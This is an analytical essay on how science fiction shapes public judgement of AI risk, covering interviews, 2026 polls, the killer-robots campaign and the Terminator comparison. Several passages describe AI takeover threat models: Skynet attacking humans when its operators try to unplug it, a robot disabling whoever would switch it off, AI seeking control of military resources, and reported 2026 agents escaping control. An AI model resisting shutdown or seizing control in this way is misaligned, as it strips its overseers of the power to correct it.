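### Predictions for AI scenarios

None of these studies concerns AI, so applying their findings to AI scenarios is an inference. The two reading experiments suggest that a single futuristic element in an ordinary scene does little harm. A scenario set in an accounts department where only the software is unusual resembles the story about the robot in the bar. A scenario that adds orbital factories, brain implants and swarms of tiny machines is more like the space-station text, and readers may follow its argument less well. If so, writers should include only the futuristic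 details their argument needs.

The film studies suggest that the speed of events could be a bigger problem than the setting. A story in which an AI goes from office assistant to ruler of the world in an afternoon is like a film in which the planet freezes in a day. Readers who find this implausible may also start to doubt slower, more likely routes to catastrophe, as the German viewers seem to have done with climate change.

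The more a reader already believes, the more belief they could lose. Before the film, 91 percent of the German viewers thought climate change very or rather probable, so their estimates had much more room to fall than to rise. Someone who has never taken an AI takeover seriously is closer to the Americans who had not heard that the Gulf Stream could stop, and a dramatic scenario may raise that person's estimate just by introducing the possibility. The same scenario could make an already worried reader less certain, and an author who tests a draft only on sceptics would miss this.

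AI scenarios may also affect worry differently than climate disaster films do. A film can make climate change seem worse than people had imagined, but readers who already know that an AI catastrophe could mean human extinction can hardly raise their estimate of the harm. A scenario would have to worry them by making the danger more vivid or more believable.

The German viewers' opinion of the media held steady, which is mildly reassuring for AI researchers who fear that an exaggerated film will discredit them. But the film's heroes were government scientists with nothing to sell, while many of the best-known warnings about AI come from people who work for the companies building it.

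## How the public uses films when judging AI

Most people who hear a warning about AI rely on films they saw years ago or know only from jokes and pictures, unlike the filmgoers in Norwich, who had just left the cinema. In *Envisioning AI futures*, Vicsek and Pinter (2026) studied how people use such films. They interviewed 60 students aged 19 to 23 at universities in Budapest, half between October 2021 and April 2022 and half between October 2024 and February 2025. They excluded anyone who studied a STEM subject or worked in IT. Only 15 of the 60 said they liked science fiction.

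The researchers asked each student to describe a very bad and a very good future with AI and robots, however unlikely. In a separate part of the interview, they asked what the student expected to happen. Asking both questions helps to distinguish students who describe a war with robots because they think it probable from those who can think of nothing else to describe.

### What the students could imagine

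Fifty of the 60 students brought up science fiction without prompting. When the interviewer asked for a distant negative future, one student answered, "Like the Matrix!" About a third used a title as shorthand like this and trusted the interviewer to fill in the rest. Eight students said that science fiction had not influenced them, but seven of them had mentioned it on their own. Another student, who had never seen *Terminator*, said, "even I am influenced by it".

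More than half of the students said the bad future was easier to talk about than the good one. Most of the good futures consisted of conveniences, such as robots that wash the dishes or a house that obeys spoken commands. Vicsek and Pinter found only a few references to positive science fiction. They call the greater difficulty of describing good futures an "imagination gap" and blame it on a shortage of stories about them.

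People could picture a future vividly without expecting it to happen. One student first thought of *The Matrix* and *Blade Runner*, but decided on reflection that the future would not turn out like that. Writers of AI catastrophe scenarios can therefore expect many readers to picture a disaster easily, but those readers may picture the one from a film and judge that instead of the one in the text.

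### A kernel of truth, a century or two away

Only six students called science fiction entirely unrealistic, and only two called it highly realistic. Students typically thought the films have "a little bit of truth in them" but exaggerate it enormously. Several worked out for themselves much of what Bostrom calls good-story bias, pointing out that a film needs conflict to attract an audience. Unlike a critic who stops at "it's a movie plot", they also thought milder versions of the same problems could be real.

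The students generally placed the extreme versions 100 to 200 years away. People who do this can accept that a catastrophe is possible without seeing any need to act. If someone gives an AI takeover a 10 percent chance over the next 200 years, spread evenly, the chance in the next decade, the period Jacob Coxon's resignation post was about, is about 0.5 percent. If the person thinks nothing can happen for the first hundred years, the chance in that decade is zero. The interviewers may have encouraged distant dates by asking for visions of AI 50 to 100 years ahead, though many answers went well beyond that.

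Vicsek and Pinter infer that people may dismiss real concerns about AI because those concerns resemble film plots. This is close to the definition of science-fiction stigma, but they didn't measure the stigma. They would have needed to present the same concern in two forms, only one of which resembled a film, and compare the reactions. No one in the interviews gave the students an expert's warning to accept or reject. The students brought up the films themselves while inventing a future.

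The participants' comments only partly support the inference. They rejected the dramatic versions and pushed them into the future, but most also treated the films as exaggerations of something real. The sample was small, young and educated, and came from one city, so the counts can't be used to estimate how common these views are among the public.

### Reacting against the films

A few students found the films so negative about AI that they became critical of the films and came to see the technology more positively. Vicsek and Pinter call this a boomerang effect. It goes further than ignoring the films, which would only leave people with the view they would have held without them. The researchers don't say exactly how many students reacted this way, and they relied on the students' own accounts of what changed their minds.

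Earlier research in Britain shows how a reference to fiction can make a fear look ridiculous. For *Science fiction fears?*, Hughes and Kitzinger (2008) held 20 focus groups with 133 people about genetically modified (GM) crops, stem cells and nanotechnology. The participants named more than 40 books and films. One woman laughed at the phrase "Franken foods" because it made her think that "monster carrots are going to chase us down the streets", which gave the whole GM debate a comical image.

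Only a few participants used the phrase this way. Others used Frankenstein to describe arrogant or incautious scientists, so people could use the same reference on either side of an argument. The carrot joke shows that people sometimes use fiction to dismiss a fear, but not that fiction caused the dismissal. The speaker also thought the campaign against GM food had been scaremongering, and may have chosen a joke that fitted that view.

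Hughes and Kitzinger concluded that fiction mattered less than how news reports first presented a technology, including who was developing it and why. For nanotechnology, fiction was often the first source people could recall, and sometimes the only one. People mentioned programmes such as *Star Trek*, where tiny robots heal an android, and some of these associations were hopeful.

### Before and after ChatGPT

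In the first round of Budapest interviews, many students had never knowingly used an advanced AI system. Several had tried only assistants such as Siri, which they didn't regard as real AI, so science fiction was often their main source of ideas about AI. By the second round, many had used ChatGPT or the image generator Midjourney. They relied less on films and talked more about misinformation, lost jobs and unfair automated decisions. The earlier students had often assumed that AI would not produce real art in the foreseeable future, but that belief had largely disappeared by 2024.

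Using AI led some students to think that the films might not be so far-fetched, since a chatbot could already converse fluently. Others thought that using the tools showed how much the films exaggerate. Both reactions are reasonable, because a fluent chatbot is evidence that machines can become very capable, and a harmless one is some evidence about how present systems behave.

The comparison between the two rounds is suggestive at best. Vicsek and Pinter interviewed different students each time, and much besides ChatGPT changed in three years. The second round also ended in February 2025, before the 2026 incidents in which AI agents escaped their users' control. Students who have read about those incidents might rely on films even less when judging AI, or might think the news has started to resemble films.

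### Reminding people of killer robots

Interviews can't show what people would have thought without a reminder of the films. In *Does Science Fiction Influence Political Fact?* (2018), the political scientists Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter tested the effect of such a reminder on a representative sample of 1,000 Americans. They asked about autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human decision, and varied whether the question called them "killer robots", as campaigners for a ban do. They also asked which of several popular science-fiction films and series people had seen. Half the sample answered this question first, so that the films would be on their minds when they gave their opinion on the weapons, and half answered it afterwards.

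Neither change had a significant effect on the sample as a whole, Young and Carpenter write on Good Authority, a political science website. People who had seen a lot of science fiction were more opposed to the weapons, and even more so when the film questions came first. The link between viewing and opposition could have many causes, since people choose what they watch. The effect of question order is better evidence because the researchers controlled the order, though it appeared only among the most devoted viewers. Thinking about films strengthened these viewers' worry about machines, whereas stigma would have weakened it.

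Carpenter had written on the blog Duck of Minerva about an earlier analysis of the wording. A commenter suspected that "killer robots" might make a serious subject sound like a comic book, and so easier to belittle. Carpenter replied that the test had allowed for either more fear or less seriousness, and had found little sign of either. But with 500 people for each wording, a difference had to be about six percentage points to stand out from chance. The test would probably have missed a shift of three or four points, or a label that frightened some people and amused an equal number of others.

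Another, simpler explanation for the null result may be that weapons that choose their own targets remind people of *The Terminator* whatever they are called. If so, the experiment shows that the words "killer robots" add little to an image people already have in mind, but it can't show how that image affects their views. The experiment measured whether people approved of a type of weapon, not whether they believed that AI could escape human control and kill everyone.

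### The reasons people give

When people explain their views in their own words, they rarely mention films. In a YouGov survey, 55 percent of Americans opposed autonomous weapons. In an early analysis, Carpenter sorted about 500 of the respondents' written explanations and reported the results in openDemocracy's *How scared are people of "killer robots" and why does it matter?*. The most common objection was that machines can't match human judgement of a situation. Many people also mentioned accountability, empathy or the danger of errors. One undecided person wrote that the idea sounded like "the terminator in real life".

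An online survey of 1,101 American adults addressed AI catastrophe more directly. It asked participants whether they agreed with a well-known statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war, and then asked them to explain why. The researchers categorized the explanations of the 342 people who disagreed, counting an answer in more than one category if it gave several reasons.

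| Reason for disagreeing | Share of the 342 |
|---|---|
| Other problems matter more | 36.0% |
| AI will not cause extinction | 23.4% |
| AI is not a threat yet | 21.6% |
| Humans will keep control of AI | 8.8% |
| AI brings benefits | 8.8% |
| AI is not capable of such harm | 5.0% |
| The fear is science fiction | 2.9% |
| AI has no physical form | 0.6% |

The science-fiction group contained about ten people, fewer than 1% of participants. Some of them dismissed the concern as science fiction, while others guessed that science fiction was why people were worried.

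These answers suggest that the film comparison isn't the public's main objection. They can't rule out its influence, because people often don't know why they believe something and may come up with a respectable reason afterwards. Someone who thought of *The Terminator* and lost interest might write only that AI won't cause extinction, and the researchers would have recorded that as the reason, since they went by what people explicitly wrote.

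The statement was also a single sentence with no plot, no characters and no description of how AI would kill anyone. Readers of a detailed takeover scenario might mention films more often. The "not yet" answers resemble what the Budapest students said. Many of these respondents treated the fact that AI can't cause extinction today as reason enough not to prioritize the risk, and didn't explain why the danger couldn't arrive soon.

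### How worried people are in 2026

Polls find widespread concern about human extinction from AI, which suggests that science-fiction stigma doesn't keep most people from taking the risk seriously. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on September 30, 73 percent of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. In a Politico poll of 2,064 adults two weeks earlier, reported in The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), 17 percent said it was "almost certain" that advanced AI would destroy humanity, 20 percent called the risk significant and 26 percent called it moderate.

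Other questions produced much lower figures. In a poll by the magazine The Argument, 27 percent of 3,008 registered voters thought it likely that AI would drive humanity extinct (Jain, 2026, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*). When YouGov asked about "a technology" ending the human race, without singling out AI, 41 percent were concerned and 45 percent were not.

| Source | What people judged | Result |
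|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac University Poll | Concern that future AI could threaten human survival | 73% very or somewhat concerned |
| The Express Tribune | Size of the risk that advanced AI destroys humanity | 63% at least moderate |
| YouGov | Concern that a technology will end the human race | 41% very or somewhat concerned |
| Jain | Whether AI is likely to cause human extinction | 27% likely |

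Much of the spread probably comes from the wording. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 5 percent can truthfully say that they are concerned and also that it isn't likely. So the 73 percent measures worry about a possibility, not the share of Americans who expect a catastrophe. The polls were also taken at different times. The Argument finished its poll on June 3, while Quinnipiac and Politico asked their questions after the public warnings of September.

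In the Politico poll, about half of the respondents thought that AI leaders who warn of human extinction believe what they say, while 26 percent thought the warnings were marketing. A far smaller share of people raised the science-fiction objection in the survey about the extinction statement, but the two figures aren't comparable, because those people had to think of science fiction by themselves, whereas the poll offered marketing as an answer. Far more people might choose "it's just science fiction" if a pollster suggested it.

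Concern about AI is widespread, but films may still attach some stigma to it, since nobody knows how many people would be concerned without them. The stigma might also affect whether people treat AI as a political priority. In The Argument's poll, only 6 percent of voters named AI as one of their two most important issues. About nine in ten of those who thought extinction likely, or a quarter of all voters, didn't name it. Jain's explanation is that the danger remains theoretical until people see AI's effects in their own lives. Embarrassment is another possible explanation, since a voter may tick "likely" on a form but feel silly telling a candidate that they worry more about AI than about rent. The poll can't distinguish between these explanations.

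People do support policies to limit the danger. Quinnipiac found that 86 percent would require AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development. In the Politico poll, 48 percent wanted to pause development and 31 percent to continue it. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) reports on an AP-NORC survey in which eight in ten wanted AI kept under human control. Some of this support comes from worries about jobs and misuse, so it doesn't show how many people take a takeover seriously.

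### Whether films make people too afraid

Figures like these can also support the opposite charge, that films have frightened people more than the evidence justifies. Paul Scharre, who wrote a book about autonomous weapons, asks whether people would fear such weapons if James Cameron had never made *The Terminator*. An article by ICDS (2018), an Estonian defence think tank, quotes him and argues that science fiction has influenced the public more than most researchers realise, and mostly for the worse. Ed Finn, whose New York Times article Young and Carpenter were answering, called stories about killer robots "a dangerous way to think about A.I." because they affect decisions about how such systems should work. On this view, lawmakers should allow for the influence of films before they treat public alarm as a reason to pause or license AI.

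The Budapest interviews give this view some support. A few students thought the films did harm and found it difficult to put them out of their minds, though they wanted to. In Young and Carpenter's experiment, devoted science-fiction viewers also became more hostile to autonomous weapons after being reminded of the films. But the experiment found no such effect in the general sample, and Young and Carpenter concluded that most opposition came from legitimate fears about the weapons themselves. Other American surveys have found that people who watch more science fiction are more supportive of artificial intelligence and gene editing, perhaps because even a frightening film can make a technology look exciting.

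The timing of the rise in concern also counts against films as the main cause. Pew Research Center (2026) has asked Americans since 2021 whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned or more excited. The share more concerned was 37 percent in 2021 and 38 percent in 2022, then jumped to 52 percent in 2023 and has stayed between 50 and 52 percent since. *The Terminator* was just as famous in 2021 as in 2023, but by 2023 ChatGPT had been released, in November 2022, and AI was constantly in the news. Films may still have shaped how people interpreted the new tools, as they did for the students who thought a fluent chatbot made the films more believable.

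People's fears also don't follow the films very closely. When Quinnipiac asked which worried them more, 52 percent chose humans using AI to do harm and 33 percent chose AI agents acting on their own. If *The Terminator* were the main source of the fear, the second group would probably be larger. Still, most Americans polled for CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) said they worry about AI models acting on their own to harm people.

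Comparing people who have seen the films with people who haven't would not easily settle the question, because the plots reach both groups. One Budapest student who never watched science fiction knew about machine takeovers from other people and internet jokes.

Even proof that films increase fear wouldn't show that people are too afraid. Suppose films have raised someone's estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe from 2 percent to 10 percent. That person has been misled if the evidence supports 2 percent, but has accidentally moved closer to the truth if it supports 20 percent. A critic who says the public is too frightened needs an estimate of the danger that doesn't depend on films, and estimates from people who study AI differ by a factor of hundreds or more.

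## Ridicule and the campaign against killer robots

A diplomat at a conference or a scientist applying for a grant may privately take AI catastrophe seriously but keep quiet to avoid ridicule. More evidence can persuade people who doubt the danger, but it may not get those who already believe in it to speak up.

Suppose, for illustration, that ten officials all privately think a strange-sounding danger deserves study. The first will say so once one other person has, the second once two have, and so on up to the tenth, who waits for ten. With nobody to start, all ten stay silent. If a respected outsider speaks up, the first official follows, then the second, and soon all ten have spoken, though nobody's opinion of the danger has changed. The officials could all be wrong, so their having been kept quiet by ridicule is no evidence that the danger is real.

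### The taboo on studying UFOs

Wendt and Duvall (2008), in *Sovereignty and the UFO*, describe what they consider an extreme case of such silence. They complain that nobody knows what the unexplained UFOs are and that governments and scientists have hardly tried to find out, although people have reported more than 100,000 UFOs since 1947. They call this a taboo, "a prohibition in the authoritative public sphere on taking UFOs seriously". They don't argue that UFOs are alien spacecraft.

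In their account, institutions maintain the taboo in four ways. Officials and experts make confident statements, such as the US Air Force's claim that UFOs don't threaten national security. Governments hold inquiries that, in Wendt and Duvall's view, reject the alien explanation in advance. They also keep reports secret. People who publicly show interest in UFOs are attacked or routinely dismissed, so others learn to censor themselves. Wendt and Duvall say that many scientists privately think UFOs deserve study but have no incentive to study them.

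Their article uses the phrase "science fictionalization" once, as part of the first technique, to describe how the media present UFOs. Applied more widely, the term means treating a real policy question as fiction. This makes the person who raises the question look foolish, so the person dismissing it doesn't have to answer.

Wendt and Duvall had some similar trouble. When a political science journal published their article, the blog Good Authority remarked that the article had already gained a degree of "notoriety".

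Their explanation for the taboo is less convincing than their description of it. They argue that modern states can command loyalty only because everyone assumes that humans alone can rule. Alien visitors with far superior technology would threaten that assumption, so states can't ask whether they exist. If this were right, an AI much more intelligent than people should be just as taboo, but politicians and heads of AI companies argue about it in public. The Pentagon has also had an office for investigating UFO sightings since 2022, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that states can't ask the question.

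A simpler explanation is that many sightings turn out to have ordinary causes, as Wendt and Duvall acknowledge, so experts expect the remaining 25 to 30 percent to have them too. On that view, the silence comes more from disbelief than from embarrassment. Outsiders can't easily tell the two apart, because either could make an official unwilling to discuss UFOs.

### The giggle factor

Asteroid impact researchers were also ridiculed, though their subject posed no challenge to human rule. The Dish's *From Amnesia To Armageddon* (2013) quotes Don Yeomans, then head of NASA's programme on near-Earth objects, who recalled a "giggle factor" twenty years earlier, with people laughing and asking when the last impact had been. The last one to do serious damage was in 1908, when an object about 300 feet across exploded over Siberia. The laughter Yeomans describes came from a lack of recent examples,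 and he doesn't mention films.

Good evidence didn't end the ridicule quickly. At Congress's request, NASA completed a study in 1992 that estimated the hazard from impactors of different sizes and proposed a strategy for dealing with it. Eleven years later, *'Giggle factor' is no laughing matter to scientists* (Lyman, 2003) reported on a meeting in Italy between scientists and government leaders. Stefan Michalowski of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), which co-sponsored the talks, said that the giggle factor was still their biggest barrier. These are recollections and impressions from people who wanted the subject to get more attention, and neither article measures how much support they lost because of the laughter.

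Even so, the field grew from almost nothing into a NASA programme, so people can make progress on a risk while others are still laughing at it. Asteroid researchers had some advantages over people who warn of an AI catastrophe. Anyone can see craters on the Moon, and geologists have linked an impact to a mass extinction 65 million years ago. Astronomers can calculate the orbits of the objects they find. Their first request, for telescopes to look for more of these objects, threatened nobody's business.

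### Why disarmament groups first said no

The campaign against autonomous weapons is a closer comparison, because its subject is AI and its critics also talk about the *Terminator* films. Charli Carpenter's *Rethinking the Political / -Science- / Fiction Nexus* (2016) examines how science fiction affected the campaign, based on long interviews with leading campaigners and observation of key campaign events. Carpenter also ran surveys, which found that the phrase "killer robots" had little effect on public opinion. Carpenter's earlier Good Authority article, *The SkyNet factor* (2014), covers much of the history.

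Scientists began warning about autonomous weapons around 2007, when reporters were already comparing the weapons to *Terminator* and *Battlestar Galactica*. In 2009 a group of scientists and philosophers formed the International Committee for Robot Arms Control. They worried mainly about the laws of war. Noel Sharkey, a robotics professor and co-founder, had said in 2008 that he saw no way for an autonomous robot to tell combatants from non-combatants, as those laws require.

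Established disarmament groups turned down the committee's request for help. According to Carpenter, they worried that people would see the issue as science fiction or accuse them of whipping up Hollywood-style fears. Both concerns were about how others would react, not about whether the weapons were dangerous. A group that depends on its reputation with diplomats can damage that reputation by taking up a subject they laugh at, which leaves it with less influence on its other causes.

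Disarmament groups also have to judge whether an issue is "ripe", meaning that governments are ready to act on it. A small organisation can reasonably put landmines, which are maiming people now, ahead of a weapon that seems decades away. A link with science fiction makes an issue seem further off than it is, and therefore less ripe. *How (not) to stop the killer robots* (Rosert and Sauer, 2020) describes how diplomats in the 1970s classed blinding lasers as "future weapons", which made them seem less urgent than napalm.

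Interviews are weak evidence about motives, since people may later give a more flattering reason for a decision. But the first statement on autonomous weapons by a disarmament group, written at the time, gives the interviews some support. The group warned that some people "may dismiss the development of autonomous military robots as 'science fiction'", and answered that militaries had already deployed systems that needed less and less human control.

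### What changed by 2013

By 2012, reports of civilians killed by American drones in countries such as Pakistan had made remote warfare a public controversy. These drones had human operators, but they made it easier to imagine weapons that worked without them. That year the weapons-law organisation Article 36 became the first non-governmental group to call for a ban on autonomous weapons. It compared them to existing weapons that go off when someone comes near and can rarely distinguish soldiers from civilians.

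In November 2012 Human Rights Watch published *Losing Humanity*, a report on trends in military robotics and their implications for the laws of war. The same month, the Pentagon issued a directive on autonomy in weapons. Because the world's most powerful military now had rules for such weapons, it was harder to call them imaginary. Rosert and Sauer explain that American doctrine defined autonomy in practical terms, as selecting and attacking targets without human intervention, and that the campaign and the International Committee of the Red Cross later adopted this definition.

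Rosert and Sauer call Human Rights Watch and the Red Cross "gatekeepers" because the two organizations largely determine which disarmament issues get attention. Both took up small arms, for example, and international talks followed, but they neglected depleted uranium and no talks took place. When Human Rights Watch took up autonomous weapons, it may have acted like the respected outsider in the example of the ten officials, because other groups no longer had to risk looking foolish alone.

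A coalition led by Human Rights Watch launched the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots in April 2013. The subject reached the United Nations that summer. In May 2014, delegates from 87 countries attended a Geneva meeting on it, where they heard from 17 experts.

### How the campaign used the name

Groups that had once avoided the subject for fear of science-fiction comparisons now put "killer robots" in their name. Marc Garlasco, an experienced disarmament campaigner, explained the reasoning to Carpenter with a line from *Game of Thrones*: "if someone calls you a name you make it your armor." He thought audiences would have the films in mind anyway, so campaigners should mention them first and then move on to the real world.

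Press releases typically used the campaign's name to catch the reader's attention, then moved quickly to scientific, technical and legal facts. Mary Wareham, the campaign's coordinator, said the campaign had stated in its first press release that it wasn't talking about the Terminator. The campaign also used humour. Its mascot was a friendly robot called David Wreckham, and Wareham said campaigners loved robots and just didn't want anyone to arm them.

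When campaigners spoke to governments and military lawyers, they replaced "killer robots" with "fully autonomous weapons". They talked about proportionality (whether the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the military gain) and "meaningful human control". According to Good Authority, campaigners described this as "de-science-fictionalizing" the issue.

Most members of the coalition also chose to emphasise human dignity, harm to civilians and the danger that such weapons would make it easier to start a war. They left out the fear that machines would turn on humanity, which is the part of *The Terminator* that people remember best. People who warn of an AI takeover can copy the campaign's humour and its use of existing examples, but they can't leave out the takeover itself.

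The campaign wasn't quite as strict about films as Carpenter's 2014 article suggests. The article says that campaigners generally avoided science-fiction metaphors, and that none mentioned *RoboCop* or *Terminator* in arguments on the floor in Geneva. But *Rethinking the Political / -Science- / Fiction Nexus* cites two pieces by Wareham from 2014, "Robocop Hits the Right Messages" and "Science Fiction May Become Reality with Killer Robots". Editors often choose headlines, but the first piece appeared on the campaign's own website. Later, the Future of Life Institute, an ally outside the coalition, helped produce the widely seen video "Slaughterbots" with advice from the computer scientist Stuart Russell.

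### Judgment Day in the headlines

The press took up the name and often added references to the films that the campaign was trying to leave behind. The Wall Street Journal ran the headline "Judgment Day for Killer Robots at the UN" above a still from *RoboCop*. Reuters ran a similar headline with a picture from *The Terminator*, and Mashable wrote that the "robopocalypse" might be coming. When the UN's disarmament chief called for a ban that August, the news appeared with a stock photo of attacking Terminators. Some authors told Carpenter that editors had added such references to their articles without their approval. In 2020, Rosert and Sauer wrote that news items still routinely came with a picture of the Terminator.

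The name "killer robots" can't fully explain these pictures, because reporters had been making the same comparisons since 2007. But the name may have encouraged editors to use them, since they are an obvious way to illustrate it.

Opponents also used the films. At the Geneva meeting, Ronald Arkin, a roboticist who defended autonomous weapons, accused the coalition of relying on "pathos" and "hype". Nils Melzer of the Geneva Centre for Security Policy opened his slides with an image from *Terminator 2* and promised to take an "objective" view instead of "demonizing" the weapons. Carpenter took this as a veiled attack on the campaigners, who could look hysterical even when their own speeches were about the laws of war.

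But some of this criticism had a serious point. An NBC News writer asked whether hysteria about robots might hold back technology that could save lives, and supporters of autonomous weapons argue that greater precision would spare civilians. Campaigners had to answer that argument whatever they thought of the word "hysteria".

### How much the name achieved

Rosert and Sauer report that governments almost unanimously credit civil society, represented by the campaign against killer robots, with putting autonomous weapons on the UN's arms control agenda. By May 2020 the campaign had 160 member organisations in 66 countries.

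It is much less clear how much of this success came from the name or from the way campaigners handled the films. The drone controversy, the Pentagon's directive and the involvement of Human Rights Watch all came within a short period, and any of them might have brought the issue to the UN under a duller title. The Human Rights Watch report was titled *Losing Humanity: The Case against Killer Robots*, so the name arrived together with the support of a powerful organisation, and no later comparison can fully separate their effects. Carpenter relied on interviews and observation within one campaign, which are good for finding out what campaigners were trying to do but can't show what would have happened if they had done something else.

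Other weapons campaigns offer a rough comparison. The table follows Rosert and Sauer's account, with the result for autonomous weapons brought up to date.

| | Blinding lasers | Landmines | Autonomous weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image before the campaign | At first a weapon of the future | An ordinary, legal weapon | A weapon of the future |
| Harm that campaigners could point to | Blindness, a familiar and much-feared injury | Lost limbs, with photographs of victims | No characteristic injury |
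| Main method | Expert meetings and quiet persuasion | Publicity, evidence and public shaming | A vivid name, publicity and briefings for governments |
| Result | Ban agreed in 1995 | Ban signed in 1997 | No treaty by late 2026 |

The treaty banning blinding lasers shows that governments can agree to ban a futuristic weapon that has no catchy nickname. The Red Cross held four meetings of experts between 1989 and 1991 to persuade governments, and did not try to mobilise the public. But by then the technology had advanced, and armies had used some versions of it in battle. Anyone could also imagine being blinded. The three cases differ in so many ways that we can't tell from comparing them whether the name "killer robots" helped or hurt.

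### The case against "killer robots"

Rosert and Sauer think the name "killer robots" is a "double-edged sword". It conveys a simple, frightening message that works well with the media and the public. It also gives the subject a "sci-fi-feel", which helps opponents say that the weapons don't exist yet and that talks about them are premature. Frank Sauer belongs to the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, so the criticism comes from someone who shares the campaign's concerns.

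The claim that the weapons don't exist was already doubtful in 2020. Rosert and Sauer point to the Harpy, a munition that circles over an area, then selects and attacks a target without human intervention. A diplomat who called the subject futuristic was wrong, but the name "killer robots" made the mistake easier to believe.

They mainly criticise the campaign for copying the one against landmines, even though autonomous weapons are a different kind of problem. Anyone can recognise a landmine, but autonomy is a function that engineers can add to almost any weapon, and an autonomous drone may look exactly like one with a remote pilot. A demand to "ban killer robots" therefore leads to long arguments about what counts as one.

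They also think the campaign relied too heavily on the claim that machines can't tell soldiers from civilians. That argument becomes weaker if the technology improves. They would put more weight on the claim that letting a machine decide whom to kill violates human dignity, which would hold even if the machine never made mistakes. They recommend a legal duty to keep weapons under human control rather than a ban on a type of weapon.

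Rosert and Sauer's evidence is that opponents used the futuristic image, and that a similar image had made blinding lasers seem less urgent in the 1970s. This doesn't show that the name changed any government's position. Opponents who wanted to delay the talks might have found another excuse. Rosert and Sauer also identify obstacles unrelated to science fiction, including the lack of an influential state to lead the effort and a rule that decisions require consensus.

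Stop Killer Robots has kept its name but now emphasizes human control more, a change that Rosert and Sauer saw beginning in 2019. The campaign calls for "new international law to ensure human control over force" on the web page that carries its *RevCon Press release Sat 21st*.

The campaign doesn't yet have the law it wants. On November 21, 2026, a UN-backed conference in Geneva agreed to spend two more years "elaborating" a possible accord, without committing to binding rules, according to *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (ABC News, 2026). *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) reports that Russia refused to accept the word "negotiate" in the final text. Most countries supported work towards a treaty, but the consensus rule lets any one country block it.

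By then, activists said, some forces in conflict zones had deployed armed drones that can strike targets independently. According to ABC News, Russia and the United States resisted because they wanted more freedom to develop such weapons. A government with that motive already takes the technology seriously, so making the subject sound less like science fiction is unlikely to change its vote.

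## How writers of AI scenarios handle the Terminator comparison

People who warn of an AI takeover have to decide whether to accept the comparison with the *Terminator* films, because they can't turn the discussion to the laws of war as campaigners against killer robots can. In March 2021 the journalist Matthew Yglesias played a clip from *Terminator 2* on the podcast The Weeds and asked Kelsey Piper, who reports on AI risk, whether the threat was "for real". Piper said she didn't think AI risk looked much like the film. In 2022 skluug, a pseudonymous writer on the Effective Altruism Forum, quoted the exchange and proposed the opposite answer: "Skynet from Terminator is what AI risk people are worried about."

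### Reasons for denying the likeness

Piper said that "crazy sci-fi" had damaged work on AI risk because people who picture robots that loathe humanity will find the subject ridiculous. She preferred a comparison with the cigarette company Philip Morris.

Others reject the comparison because they think it is inaccurate. *Your essential guide to the rise of the intelligent machines*, an article in The Conversation, says the risks "in no way resemble" the popular image of the Terminator. The Terminator is strong, armoured and relentless, but it lacks the extreme intelligence that the article considers the real danger. In a 2018 interview that skluug quotes, the podcaster Sam Harris dismissed the idea of spontaneously malicious machines as a "cartoon fear". Eliezer Yudkowsky agreed, and complained about journalists who put a picture of the Terminator on every article.

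The Terminator comparison can refer to either the android that Arnold Schwarzenegger plays or Skynet, the military system that sends it. The Conversation article is right about the android, but Skynet is much closer to what AI researchers worry about. Yglesias draws this distinction in Slow Boring's *The case for Terminator analogies*, where he writes that the AI risk in the films has nothing to do with Schwarzenegger and happens offscreen, when Skynet starts a nuclear war. Much of the dispute goes away once people say which machine they mean.

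### What the films get right and wrong

In the Terminator films, Skynet attacks people to protect itself, not because it hates them, much as Stuart Russell's coffee-fetching robot would disable a person who might switch it off. In the first film, a soldier from the future explains that Skynet came to see everyone as a threat, including people on its own side. In the second, its operators panic at how fast it learns and try to unplug it, so it fires missiles at Russia, knowing that the Russian counterattack will kill its enemies at home. skluug therefore thinks that critics are wrong to attribute hatred to Skynet, and may be confusing the films with *The Matrix*, in which a machine calls humanity a plague.

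| What the films get right | What the films get wrong |
|---|---|
| People give a powerful system control of something vital | The plot depends on time travel |
| The system interprets its task in a way they did not intend | The threat on screen is mostly a robot with a gun |
| It improves faster than they can follow | Skynet does nothing especially clever |
| It resists when they try to switch it off | Humans and machines fight on fairly even terms |
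| Military rivalry keeps such projects going | In the second film, destroying one company's research seems to save the world |

The third film corrects the last of these errors by revealing that the heroes only delayed Skynet. Yglesias values this because he thinks neither sabotage nor a ban in one country would work while rival armies continue their research. In his view, somebody has to solve the technical problem of building a safe system.

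Some of the films' errors make the real danger look smaller. A superintelligent machine would probably not give humans a fair fight, and skluug suggests that the films show one because there would be no story if humans had no chance. skluug argues that someone who objects to the comparison on these grounds should call AI risk "worse than Terminator" rather than unlike it.

The films also show only one way things could go wrong. In Vox, Dylan Matthews used two scenarios by the AI researcher Paul Christiano to argue that an AI disaster wouldn't look like *The Terminator*. Matthews took the "influence" that AI systems seek in the second scenario to mean persuasion. Christiano replied that he had meant control of resources in general, including the military, and that the second scenario "really is more like Terminator". He couldn't tell whether the misunderstanding had led to the article's theme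 or resulted from it. If the theme came first, the wish to deny the likeness had distorted the article's account of the scenario.

### Whether the audience matters

Skluug thinks people often deny the resemblance to *The Terminator* because they fear sounding silly, and called denial for that reason "fundamentally dishonest". Denial can also confuse listeners, who may suspect the speaker of hiding something if they hear that the danger isn't like the film and then hear about machines exterminating humanity. Skluug would admit with good humour that the idea sounds crazy and then defend it.

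Some readers of the post replied that whether to make the comparison depends on the audience. Busy people decide quickly whether an idea deserves their attention. Engineers and policy officials have practical jobs, and many already doubt that AI could cause a catastrophe. A film comparison may interest the general public but put these listeners off, or make them think the speaker got the idea from a film. Skluug conceded that the charge of dishonesty had been too idealistic, but pointed out that experts also have friends and relatives who may find their work strange. At a party, any short explanation of AI takeover will sound like famous science fiction.

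The reply is plausible, and disarmament groups' early reluctance to campaign against autonomous weapons gives it some support. But nobody in the exchange had measured how engineers or officials respond. One reader reported that the comparison usually made the danger feel more real, as long as the speaker immediately pointed out the differences. That is one person's experience, probably with listeners already willing to talk.

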